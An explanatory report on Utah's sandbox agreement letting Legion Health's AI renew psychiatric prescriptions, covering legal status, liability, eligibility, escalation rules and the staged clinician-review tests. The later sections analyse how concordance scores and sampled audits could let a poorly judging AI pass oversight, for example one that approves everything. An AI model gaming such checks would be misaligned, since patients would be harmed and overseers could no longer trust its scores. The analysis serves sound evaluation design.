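In March 2026 Utah agreed not to take action against Legion for letting AI renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. The agreement lasts 12 months and comes with conditions. The state did not license the AI or endorse the product. Federal law still applies, and a patient who is harmed can still sue. The service had still not opened nearly nine months after the agreement.

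### How the agreement works

If a company's software renewed prescriptions without special permission, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses clinicians, could treat that as practicing medicine without a license. It could also discipline a doctor who let the software use their name and license. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of AI Policy and a program, often called a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI products that existing rules would block.

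A company enters the program by signing a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that lets it use a particular AI product despite a rule that would otherwise prevent it. The state can offer lower fines, time to fix a violation before any penalty, or terms written for that product. In return, the contract must limit the product's use, list the safeguards, and specify what the company will tell consumers and report to the state.

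To qualify, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, and that the potential benefits to consumers "may outweigh" the risks. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for drug makers, who must show that a new drug works before anyone can sell it. A low standard suits a program meant to gather evidence, but it means Legion did not have to prove its service safe to get the agreement.

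The office cannot grant this relief alone. The head of the agency that enforces the rule, which for Legion is the Division, must also sign, because only that agency can promise not to enforce it. Even together, the office and the agency cannot rewrite the rule, as the Utah Office of AI Policy explains. Only the legislature can change a law, and an agency must use formal rulemaking to change its own rules.

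Under the act, signing an agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state." Legion called its agreement "approval" in a post on Y Combinator's site, though "permission" would be more accurate. The state evidently foresaw this problem in its first prescribing agreement, with Doctronic, which bars that company from mentioning the agreement in advertising without the office's written consent.

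### Which rules Utah has relaxed

In its summary of the Legion agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes only that the state waives "specific" enforcement by the Division over the use of AI to authorize renewals by telehealth. Doctronic, which runs a general medical chatbot, has used AI to handle renewals in Utah since January 2026, from a list of nearly 200 common drugs. Its contract shows what such a waiver can include, and Legion's waiver is probably similar because it concerns the same activity under the same statute.

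The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. In it, the Division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes parts of the state's telehealth law, which normally bars clinicians from prescribing based solely on an online questionnaire or a patient-supplied medical history. Doctronic's AI counts as complying if it follows the steps in the company's proposal.

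Doctronic's AI also does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as a telehealth clinician must. For someone like Denise, whose family doctor holds her chart, a renewal could be missing from the history her doctor relies on. The state seems to have recognized this, since *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical licensing board, lists better health records and continuity of care among later improvements to the Doctronic pilot.

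All other laws stay in force. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. It may not sell that data or use it for advertising, even with the names removed. The waiver covers only the service in the contract. If Legion's AI raised Denise's dose instead of renewing her prescription, the Division could act against Legion as though there were no agreement.

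### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the AI renews Denise's sertraline without detecting that she has become manic, and she is seriously harmed. She could sue for malpractice, just as she could if a doctor had approved the renewal. She would probably sue the medical practice, Legion Health PA, and the prescriber of record, and perhaps also the software supplier, Legion Health, Inc. She would have to show that the decision fell below an acceptable standard of care and caused the harm.

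A court might find it hard to set the standard, because it could compare the AI with a careful psychiatrist or with the busy doctor who would otherwise have handled the request. Courts have had little chance to decide which comparison is fair.

Utah has tried to ensure that patients can sue someone who is able to pay. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires a prescriber of record for every renewal. Before enrolling its first patient, each company must also have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's decisions, or insure itself. A company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm in general. Some of these rules may come from experience, since the state's slides also mention changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability."

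Self-insurance means the company pays claims from its own funds, so a patient's compensation would depend on Legion still having money when the case ended. Malpractice suits can take years, and many start-ups do not last that long. A policy from an outside insurer would protect Denise much better.

The office also says that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched," but Doctronic's contract does not support that. The Division agrees in the contract not to pursue clinicians for unlawful or unprofessional conduct merely because they are the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they do not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. The exemption is narrow, and without it few doctors would risk their licenses on software. But it means that a prescriber who has never seen a request faces little risk of discipline from the Division if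 the AI makes a mistake.

That leaves patients to rely mostly on lawsuits, which are poorly suited to the most common kinds of harm. If a bad renewal gave Denise a month of avoidable side effects, few lawyers would take her case.

Under the act, the state is not responsible for losses that arise from a pilot, and Doctronic agreed to cover claims against the two state agencies. The office must audit each company regularly, and it can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. If it ended Legion's agreement, the company would have to stop its AI renewals or be subject to the ordinary rules, and Denise would have to go back to her family doctor.

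### Why the FDA has stayed out

Utah can waive only its own rules. States license the people who practice medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. An AI that renews prescriptions resembles both a practitioner and a device, and which law applies is not settled.

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Doctronic's service is a device under the FDA's guidance. Bressman noted that Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Broadly, the exemption covers software that advises a clinician and lets the clinician check the reasons for the advice. Legion's first phase would come fairly close to qualifying, because a clinician would review every request before the renewal went out. Once the AI could send renewals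 straight to the pharmacy, it would have no clinician to advise, and the argument for an exemption would be much weaker.

Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. But members of Congress have proposed a bill that would allow AI to prescribe with a state's approval. As Bressman points out, the bill is a sign that current law is at best unclear. In April the bill was still in committee.

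Federal law also requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe drugs such as sertraline, which may be one reason Utah insists on a prescriber of record. Nobody has tested whether merely naming one satisfies the federal requirement.

The FDA seems willing to leave the matter to the states for now. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the agency had signaled it did not plan to intervene. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the fuller text in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation." Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. One of them, Adam Oskowitz, said the company tried "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

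The FDA has deferred before to states that authorized a practice under their own laws, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the Doctronic pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. But the FDA could change its mind under a different administration, and Utah's agreement would not protect Legion if it did. The office says that its pilots leave the FDA's powers intact. Under its contract, Doctronic must obtain any federal permits it needs.

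### From signature to a promised launch

Legion and the state signed the agreement in mid-March 2026, and the company announced it later that month. The state had posted the text by early April, according to TechRepublic. The technology site The Verge covered the story on 3 April, and other outlets quickly repeated it, including PYMNTS, whose *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* described a one-year pilot at $19 a month. At that point patients could only join a waitlist.

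Several outlets suggested that the service was already running. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026), also from 3 April, said that Legion "has launched a pilot" and that the service had begun rolling out that month. DistilINFO had already said in a headline that AI "now prescribes" mental health drugs in Utah.

Legion's own post on Y Combinator's site encouraged the mistake, since the company wrote there that it was "now launching the next step."

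When Constantin wrote about the launch on 2 December, it was planned for the end of the year, and no launch had been reported by 5 December. The April articles are still online, so people who look up the company could easily conclude that its AI has been renewing prescriptions since the spring.

Neither Legion nor the state appears to have explained the delay. The company needed clinicians with Utah licenses, a way to verify prescriptions, and insurance for a kind of risk few insurers have experience with. In April, most members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused but tightened the pilot's supervision, and Legion may have had to meet some of the new requirements while it was preparing.

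Doctronic launched publicly in January, only about ten weeks after signing its contract. Other companies have since caught up with Legion. In October the state approved three more health AI pilots (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI now has an agreement for prescription renewals as well. Two of the newer pilots go further than Legion's by letting AI recommend treatment for a new problem, one for mild acne and the other for physical therapy.

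### How much of the 12 months is left

Legion's permission lasts for 12 months, but Utah's public summaries do not give a start date. Doctronic's 12 months began when the last party signed its contract, more than two months before its service was announced. If Legion's agreement works the same way, it will expire in mid-March 2027, and a launch on December 31, 2026 would leave about ten and a half weeks to operate.

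A company that wants an extension must ask at least 30 days before its term ends, which for Legion would mean mid-February. By then the service would have been open for about six weeks, and the state might have received only one monthly report.

It would also be difficult to collect much evidence before the agreement expired. Utah wants clinicians to check the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterward. Legion would need about 17 requests a day from its first day to reach 1,250 by mid-March, which is a lot for a new service in a state where the company has had no clinic.

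Legion may have more time than this. Under the act, the 12 months are the period in which the relief is "in effect," so the parties could have agreed on a later start or could amend the contract to allow one. The office can also grant up to two 12-month extensions. If the term began at signature, two extensions would carry the pilot to March 2029.

Doctronic's contract allows only one extension. The legislature apparently raised the limit in a 2026 bill that the governor signed on 18 March, according to the Better Utah Institute. Legion signed its contract at almost the same time, so it may also allow only one extension, although the office now tells companies that two are possible.

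The state will probably grant Legion at least one extension if the company asks, though the office is free to refuse. Utah set up the program to learn from these pilots, and by February it will have learned very little from this one.

Utah would have to change its law or rules to make the service permanent, since an extension would not do so. The options listed in the state's slides include letting AI work under a physician's supervision, much as some nurse practitioners do, and licensing it roughly as the state licenses doctors, with training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Officials were asking the medical board to help assess these ideas and about 40 proposals for new pilots.

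### Was Legion the first?

In the same post on Y Combinator's site, Legion wrote that "to our knowledge" it was the first mental health company ever allowed to let AI provide medical care. This may well be true, but only because the claim is limited to mental health companies. Another company already had permission to let AI renew psychiatric drugs.

Doctronic had that permission about five months earlier. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, includes antidepressants among the nearly 200 drugs on Doctronic's list. The Utah Department of Commerce's January announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called Doctronic's program the first state-approved program in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The state has since removed at least two drugs from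 the list, the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide, but neither is an antidepressant.

It is unclear whether Doctronic's AI has renewed anyone's antidepressant, but Legion's claim is also about permission, and Doctronic received permission first. Legion can more fairly claim the first such agreement written specifically for psychiatric patients, with rules for escalating signs of mania or suicidal thoughts.

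### Plans for other states

In the spring, Legion promised a nationwide service in 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, the service was not open in any state.

Legion could not keep the promise entirely on its own. Its agreement with Utah does not apply in other states, such as Nevada or Colorado, so the company would need a waiver or a new law almost everywhere it wanted to offer AI renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Texas and Wyoming among the states that are waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir.

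Texas would be the obvious next state for Legion, because the company could begin with its own patients. A good record in Utah would help it make the case for expanding, but if the service launched at the end of December, Legion would not have that record until well into 2027.

Legion plans to use its new funding to expand, but the expansion does not have to involve AI renewals. Pennic describes it as a way to widen access to Legion's care. The company could do that by opening its ordinary clinic in more states, which would not require a waiver for AI prescribing.

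## What would happen when a patient asks the AI for a refill?

Denise would first prove who she is and what she takes, then answer questions about her health. If her request met all the rules, the AI would renew her sertraline at the same dose and send the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise it would hand the request to a clinician licensed in Utah. It could not offer her a lower dose or a different antidepressant.

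### From the request to the pharmacy

Denise would have to contact Legion herself, and she might not think of it in time. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a professor of pharmacy, says of the Doctronic pilot that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them. The pharmacy may then ask the family doctor to renew the prescription, as usual. Denise would also need to have joined Legion's service, which the company was advertising in April at $19 a month.

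The service would tell the patient that she was dealing with AI, and she would have to agree to that before continuing. She could ask for a human at any point without giving a reason.

Next she would show a government ID, such as a driver's license, and take a selfie. Pennic calls this "biometric" verification, which normally means that software compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. The check makes it harder for a stranger to get drugs in Denise's name, but someone else, such as her husband, could still type the answers that follow.

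The patient would then have to prove that she already has a prescription. She could do this with a photo of the label or pill bottle, for example, Hart writes in *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*. A label normally carries the drug, the dose, the prescriber's name and the date. But if her doctor had told her last week to stop taking sertraline, the label wouldn't show it.

Legion writes on Y Combinator's site that its safety review also draws on "medication and chart context." But it has no chart for Denise and has not explained where it would get one. One possible source is Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which concerns Doctronic, compares such a record with a full medical chart. The AI could learn from the pharmacy record that Denise collects 90 tablets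 every three months, but it could not see her doctor's notes, her diagnoses or a recent hospital discharge summary.

In that memo, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. Officials reasoned that Doctronic's formulary already left out the drugs for which a full chart matters most. This argument is weaker for Legion, whose formulary is mostly antidepressants. The memo lists a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an SSRI, a type of antidepressant, as one example of what a pharmacy record can miss.

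The AI would then ask Denise about her symptoms, any side effects and whether the sertraline still helps. It would also ask about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. Hart says these last questions are meant to log red flags.

That covers much of what a careful clinician would ask, but the published descriptions do not mention asking about new medicines. If Denise had started taking ibuprofen every day, it would not appear in her pharmacy record, because she can buy it without a prescription. Utah evidently takes this kind of risk seriously, since officials proposed in the May memo that before every renewal, Doctronic's AI ask patients on certain blood thinners whether they had recently started taking a painkiller of this type.

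Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the Drug Topics advisory board, doubts that AI could cope when a patient's psychiatric medication needs adjusting because of "sudden extraordinary events." Suppose Denise's husband had died a month ago. The AI would only have to recognize that she needed a clinician, which is easier than working out a new treatment. But she would have to mention the death or describe how she had been feeling since.

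If nothing in her answers ruled out a renewal, the AI would approve it. Constantin reported that Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, says a routine refill should be "nearly instantaneous." The first patients would probably wait longer, because a clinician would check each of the first 250 requests before anything went to a pharmacy.

The pharmacy would receive a prescription in the name of Legion's prescriber of record, not Denise's family doctor. Drug Topics reports that companies must mark AI renewals as coming from an automated system, although the article is mainly about Doctronic. The pharmacist could still question the prescription, using a direct line to a licensed professional that Legion would have to provide. If Denise had recently collected a blood thinner from the same pharmacy, the pharmacist might notice the combination even if the AI had not asked about it.

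### Who would qualify

TechRepublic and Hart report the following conditions. The patient must:

- live in Utah and be in the state when using the service
- already have a clinician's prescription for a drug on the formulary
- want the same drug at the same dose, with no recent change to either
- have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year
- see a health care provider after ten refills or six months, whichever comes first

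Denise seems to meet all of these. The press reports leave out how many weeks count as "recent," but that doesn't matter for her because her dose has been the same for two years. It would determine whether someone whose dose went up two months ago could use the service.

The ten-refill limit in the last condition would rarely matter. To use ten refills in six months, a patient would need a new supply about every 18 days, and most people on maintenance medications collect 30 or 90 days' worth at a time. Denise would reach the six-month limit after two 90-day supplies. Her family doctor's last prescription covered almost a year, so the AI service could have her see a clinician more often than her doctor does.

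It is not quite clear when the six months begin. If they began at Denise's last appointment, she might already be past the limit. But the Utah Office of AI Policy describes a limited number of refills before a visit is due, which suggests the six months start with the first AI renewal.

The sources are also inconsistent about who must have written the original prescription. Hart writes in one place that it can come from a clinician and in another that patients must already be on a treatment plan with a psychiatrist. The second version would exclude Denise, along with most people who take antidepressants. The state's description of the pilots refers to prescriptions that "a licensed clinician already wrote," so her family doctor's should count. But on the same page, officials write "licensed physician," which, taken literally, would exclude prescriptions from nurse practitioners. They are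 probably using the two terms loosely.

Some of these conditions are easier to verify than others. Pharmacy records would normally show a change of dose, but not that a patient had spent a week in a psychiatric ward last spring. Without her chart, the AI would have to rely on what she told it.

### Which drugs the AI could renew

TechRepublic's April article names 13 drugs, and Pennic's December article names five of them.

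| Type | Named in April | Also named in December |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs | Citalopram, escitalopram, fluoxetine, paroxetine, sertraline | Escitalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline |
| SNRIs | Desvenlafaxine, duloxetine, venlafaxine XR | Duloxetine, venlafaxine XR |
| Other antidepressants | Bupropion SR and XL, mirtazapine, trazodone | None |
| Other drugs for anxiety | Buspirone, hydroxyzine | None |

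The letters XR, SR and XL mark tablets or capsules that release the drug slowly.

The agreement probably covers 15 drugs, the number Hart gives. TechRepublic's list has 14 if the two forms of bupropion are counted separately, but it may be incomplete because TechRepublic introduces it with "including." Utah says its shortest formulary has "roughly 20" drugs, which is probably a generous rounding.

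The shorter December list is harder to interpret. Pennic writes that the pilot covers "specifically" those five drugs, which sounds complete. But two days earlier, Constantin described the scope as non-controlled medicines "such as common treatments for depression and anxiety" and did not mention a limit of five. The Utah Office of AI Policy's page on all three refill pilots, including Legion's, lists changes only to Doctronic's contract, among them the removal of two drugs.

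So Utah has most likely not cut Legion's list of drugs. Pennic may have named only some of them, or Legion may have decided to start with fewer than the agreement allows. Starting with those five would make sense, because they are all SSRIs or SNRIs and require similar safety questions. Someone who takes bupropion should check that the service covers it before paying for a subscription.

The reasons for the exclusions are clearer. Utah's general policy is to be more cautious when a wrong answer could do more harm and when that harm would be harder to undo. Each excluded group also has a specific medical problem.

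| Excluded | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Controlled substances, including most ADHD stimulants | People can abuse them, and the law limits refills |
| Benzodiazepines and hypnotics (sleeping pills) | Regular use can cause dependence, and stopping suddenly can be dangerous |
| Antipsychotics | They can affect weight, blood sugar and movement, so patients need tests and examinations |
| Clozapine, an antipsychotic also excluded by name | It can destroy white blood cells, so patients need blood counts |
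| Lithium | The effective dose is close to the toxic dose, so patients need blood tests |
| Valproate | It can damage the liver and cause birth defects |
| Any drug that needs a new laboratory test or ECG for safe renewal | The AI cannot judge safety from the patient's answers alone |

Those rules include nothing about blood pressure, which venlafaxine can raise without the patient feeling anything. Nau makes a similar point about Doctronic's AI, which, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of someone asking for more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Legion's AI could ask venlafaxine patients for a recent reading, but it is unclear from the public descriptions whether it would.

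### How much would the AI model decide?

Legion does not appear to have named the model that would question patients. Its job adverts list OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers, so the model may well come from one of them. Fixed rules would limit what the model could do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes "conservative eligibility gates" and "hard stops," and says companies must build tools that cannot continue past a hard stop. Physicians must also set the protocol under which the AI issues prescriptions.

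Ordinary software can do many of the checks without a language model. It can look up sertraline on the formulary, compare the requested dose with the dose on the label, and count the months since the last required visit. It will give the same answer every time, and an auditor can test it easily.

Judging a patient's health is harder to reduce to rules. Suppose Denise writes that she has been "a bit wired lately." She may have drunk too much coffee, or she may be becoming manic. If a language model screens the message and doesn't flag it, the hard stop for mania won't be triggered, because that rule depends on an earlier step to detect the danger.

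Legion could reduce this risk by asking some questions on a simple form. A "yes" to "Have you needed much less sleep than usual without feeling tired?" could stop the renewal automatically, regardless of how the model interpreted the rest of the conversation. The conversation would still be useful because the model could follow up on odd answers and catch problems the form does not ask about. The safest design would probably use both and let either one stop the renewal. Legion has not published enough detail to show whether it plans to do this.

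MacWaters told Hart that the process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment." That is true in that the ID, the label and the pharmacist are separate checks. But the ID and label only establish who Denise is and what she takes, and the pharmacist may know little about her mood. Unless Legion gets her chart, it would have to judge whether she is well mostly from what she says, however many questions it asks.

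### When a clinician would take over

The AI must escalate a refill request to a human if there are signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, mania or its milder form, hypomania, or severe side effects. These are the most urgent cases. It must also escalate if the patient's symptoms are getting worse, the drug has stopped working, or the patient's pregnancy status has changed. The same applies if the identity or prescription details do not match, or if the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review even if the AI flags no problem.

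The Utah Office of AI Policy tells companies to treat an escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly. It also says it writes the agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less." That is hard to achieve completely. Even without a bonus for approving more renewals, Legion would save money by escalating fewer of them, because it would have to pay a clinician to handle each escalated request. Much of its business plan depends on using less of clinicians' time.

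Utah's summary says the AI must escalate "immediately," and its page for patients says they will be "quickly connected to a clinician." But TechRepublic reports a much looser deadline, under which urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. The AI could stop the renewal at once, but the patient might wait much longer to reach a clinician.

How much longer depends on what "business hours" means. If Denise's request triggered an urgent review at 4 p.m. on a Friday and only the hours from 9 to 5 counted, the deadline would be 4 p.m. on Wednesday. If every hour of a weekday counted, it would be 4 p.m. on Monday. The request would only have to be in the queue by the deadline, so a clinician might not open it until later.

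That may be acceptable for a mismatched label, but it is too slow for someone who is thinking about suicide. Neither Legion nor Utah's summaries describe what such a patient would see on the screen in the meantime. At a minimum, the service should give the number of the national suicide and crisis line, 988, which people can call or text at any hour, and tell anyone in immediate danger to call 911. This information should appear before the patient can close the page, along with a clear warning that Legion's staff might not read the answers until after the weekend.

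Patients may have a faster way to reach a person. On its page about the pilots, Utah promises patients "in any active pilot" round-the-clock access to a free telehealth consultation with a physician. However, the promise appears in a section about pilots that let AI start new treatments, so it may not apply to Legion. If it does, patients would still have to ask for the consultation, which is a lot to expect of someone in crisis.

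A patient may also run out of tablets while waiting. In Utah, a pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its May memo. The patient must currently be taking the drug, and the pharmacy must have it on file. The pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the same quantity as last time, so a delay at Legion need not leave Denise without sertraline.

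### Three requests

Denise's own request is the simplest. She has twelve tablets left, her mood is good and she has no troubling side effects. Sertraline is on every version of the formulary, and the dose on her label matches her request. The AI should renew the prescription, and if hers were among the first 250 requests, a clinician would probably approve it after a short review. Her family doctor might never hear about it. Nau warns that under Doctronic's pilot, a patient's usual prescriber would find out about a renewal only by looking for it.

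Marcus, another invented patient, is 27 and has taken escitalopram for a year. He tells the AI that the drug is working brilliantly. He sleeps three hours a night, feels unusually energetic and has started planning two businesses. He might get his best score yet on a depression questionnaire, since he is neither sad nor tired. If the AI checked only whether his depression had returned, it would renew the drug.

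The AI should stop instead, because needing so little sleep while feeling full of energy is a classic sign of mania or hypomania. A clinician would have to find out how long this has been going on and whether it has happened before, and decide whether Marcus should stop taking escitalopram. Marcus may not think anything is wrong, so the AI cannot rely on him to report a problem. The published list of questions does not mention sleep or energy, but Legion will need to ask about both to detect mania reliably.

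Stopping the renewal would not necessarily keep Marcus off the drug. He may have tablets left, and a pharmacist who knows nothing about his answers could give him an emergency refill. He could also seriously harm himself over a weekend while waiting for a clinician. Legion could reduce both risks by calling him the same day and contacting his pharmacy and usual prescriber, but the public descriptions include none of these steps.

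Ruth, the last invented patient, is 58 and has taken lithium for bipolar disorder for twenty years. If she asks for a refill, the decision is easy because software can check that lithium is excluded and send her request to a person. The formulary limits only the AI, so a clinician could still consider renewing the prescription, but would need recent blood tests and might send Ruth back to her own psychiatrist. Lithium is not a controlled substance, so a pharmacist could give her an emergency supply in the meantime.

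But suppose Ruth also takes sertraline and asks Legion to renew only that. The drug is on the formulary and her dose has not changed. The reported rules stop the AI from renewing lithium, but they do not clearly exclude a patient who takes it. A clinician would want to look more closely, because her lithium suggests she has bipolar disorder, and sertraline could help trigger a manic episode. Taking the two together also slightly raises the risk of a dangerous excess of serotonin activity.

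Utah requires the AI to refer cases that exceed agreed complexity thresholds, and Ruth's should qualify. But the AI would first have to learn about the lithium, either from pharmacy records or by asking her to list everything she takes. If it had only a photo of her sertraline bottle, her request would look just like Denise's.

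## How will anyone know whether the AI decides correctly?

Utah's main test is whether a clinician would make the same decision as the AI. Clinicians would check the first 1,250 requests and a small sample after that, and they would have to agree with the AI almost every time before it was given more autonomy. There are no results yet. Good scores would show that the AI handles ordinary requests like Denise's much as a clinician would, but they would reveal little about rare, dangerous mistakes or whether patients stay well.

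### The three stages

In the first stage, a clinician reviews each of the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy. Legion can move on only if the AI and the reviewer reach the same decision on more than 98% of requests (the concordance rate). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the reviewer is a licensed physician, but TechRepublic, describing the full agreement, says a Utah-licensed "clinician," which could include a nurse practitioner.

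In the second stage, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician checks the next 1,000 requests afterward. The threshold rises to more than 99%. Neither Legion nor the state has announced a deadline for these checks. If the AI wrongly renewed escitalopram for Marcus, the patient who was sleeping three hours a night, a clinician who saw the case the next morning could still phone him, but a review at the end of the month might come too late to help.

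After that, clinicians would audit a random 5% to 10% each month, according to Pennic. Incidents would trigger further audits, according to TechRepublic. In a May letter to Utah, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cited medical scholars' concern that staged designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous."

If the AI granted 1,000 renewals a month and one in 400 were a serious error, it would make two or three serious errors a month. A 5% sample would include one of them about every eight months, and a 10% sample about every four. Sampling could reveal a general decline in the quality of the AI's decisions, but Legion would mostly have to learn of rare errors from patients and pharmacists.

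A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to the next stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Officials have not said publicly whether Legion could then fix its AI and start a new count of 250.

### How much could 1,250 requests prove?

The first threshold, agreement in more than 98% of 250 cases, allows at most four disagreements. The second allows at most nine in 1,000.

Four disagreements in 250 is a rate of 1.6%, but the AI's long-run rate could be quite different because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, runs from roughly 0.4% to 4%. An AI that barely passed might therefore disagree with clinicians on one request in 25. For nine disagreements in 1,000, the interval is about 0.4% to 1.7%.

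A weaker system could also pass the first stage by luck. An AI that disagreed with clinicians 3% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing. If Legion could retry with new batches of 250, its chance of passing within five attempts would be about even. The AI would almost certainly fail the second stage, but during that stage its renewals would reach pharmacies before anyone checked them.

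Serious errors should be much rarer than disagreements, and therefore harder to measure. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If clinicians found no serious errors in all 1,250 requests, the upper limit would be 3/1,250, or about one in 400. At 10,000 renewals a year, that would mean up to 24 serious errors, though the real number could be zero.

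These calculations assume that the first requests resemble later ones and that each provides separate evidence. But the first people to try an AI service may be unusually healthy or comfortable with technology, and one patient may make several requests. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If Legion's first 250 requests came from 150 people, they would provide less evidence of how the AI handles different patients than requests from 250 people would.

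If 250 requests were spread evenly over 15 drugs, each drug would have about 17. Even if clinicians agreed with the AI on all 17, the true disagreement rate for that drug could be as high as 16%. Common drugs such as sertraline would probably account for most of the requests, though, and some others might have only two or three. If Legion started with only the five drugs that Pennic names, the average would be 50 per drug.

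Evaluating the AI's decisions on similar drugs together is reasonable up to a point, because it would ask much the same questions about sertraline and escitalopram. But a hundred good decisions about sertraline wouldn't show whether the AI asks patients taking venlafaxine about their blood pressure.

### What a high score can hide

Most eligible patients should be doing well, so a clinician would approve most of their requests. Suppose clinicians would approve 990 of 1,000 requests and stop the other ten as unsafe. One program approves all 1,000. Another stops the ten unsafe requests but also escalates ten patients who were fine.

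| | Approves everything | Errs on the side of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 10 | 0 |
| Safe requests escalated | 0 | 10 |
| Concordance | 99% | 99% |

The first program has no medical judgment, yet it would have about a 90% chance of passing Legion's first stage. Its chance of passing the second stage would be a little under half, since Utah requires more than 99% there. If clinicians would approve 995 of every 1,000 requests, the program would probably pass both stages.

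The two kinds of mistake need to be counted separately because their consequences are very different. A needless escalation makes Denise wait and takes up some of a Legion clinician's time, while a wrong approval could leave Marcus taking a drug that makes his mania worse. Doctronic's contract requires separate agreement rates for approvals and denials. In its early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's approvals but only 69% of its refusals, a difference that a single rate would not show. Legion must report "concordance rates" each month, which may be split the same way, but the published thresholds are single figures.

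It is also unclear whether escalated requests count toward those thresholds. The Utah Office of AI Policy writes in its FAQ about all the refill pilots that a physician first reviews "each refill the AI recommends," which suggests that only approvals count. But its summary of Legion's agreement refers to the first 250 "requests," which suggests that escalations count too.

If only approvals count toward the score, Legion could raise it by escalating every doubtful case. That would be safe, but it could make the service much less useful without lowering the score. If escalations also count, each unnecessary one could count as one of the four disagreements Legion is allowed. That would give Legion another reason, besides the cost of clinicians' time, to make the AI less cautious.

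A single score also treats all disagreements alike. On the published thresholds, an AI that missed four patients with suicidal thoughts would score no worse than one that needlessly escalated four healthy patients. For Doctronic, reviewers must re-examine each disagreement and rate its risk by an established academic method, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Legion should do the same and publish the ratings.

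### What would the reviewer see?

The state's descriptions imply that reviewers would see the AI's recommendation, since their job is to check refills the AI has already recommended. Neither Legion nor the state has described a step in which the clinician decides first.

The order matters because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion, especially after it has been right many times. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warned about this "automation bias" in a letter on the Doctronic pilot. A clinician who has just approved 40 straightforward requests may barely read the next one. Approving it would raise the AI's score, even if the clinician would have decided differently without seeing the AI's decision. Legion could avoid most of this problem by having reviewers record their own decision first.

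Clinicians also disagree with each other. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two clinicians would agree on only 95% of Legion's requests, a score above 98% might mean that the reviewers were deferring to the AI. Legion's patients and drugs are less varied than Doctronic's, so clinicians may well agree more often on its requests. Utah could measure how often they agree by having two clinicians independently review some of the same requests.

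Even an independent reviewer could miss information the AI failed to collect. If the AI never learned that Ruth takes lithium, both it and the reviewer would probably approve her sertraline, and the renewal would count as a success. To catch such errors, a clinician would have to phone some patients or check their full charts.

The reviewers would presumably work for Legion, and they would know that a fifth disagreement could hold the company back. Most would probably be honest, but they might tend to decide close calls in the company's favor. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it verifies companies' key figures, and it has started an outside evaluation of Doctronic. In an analysis of the Doctronic pilot in the journal JAMA Health Forum, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who also advises Utah on health AI, called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

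Real requests are a slow way to test for rare dangers, because the first 250 might include only two or three that the AI should stop. The office could also submit 300 requests from invented patients who mention signs of mania in different ways, some indirect. This would put no real patients at risk, and if the AI stopped all 300, its miss rate on similar cases would be below about 1% by the rule of three.

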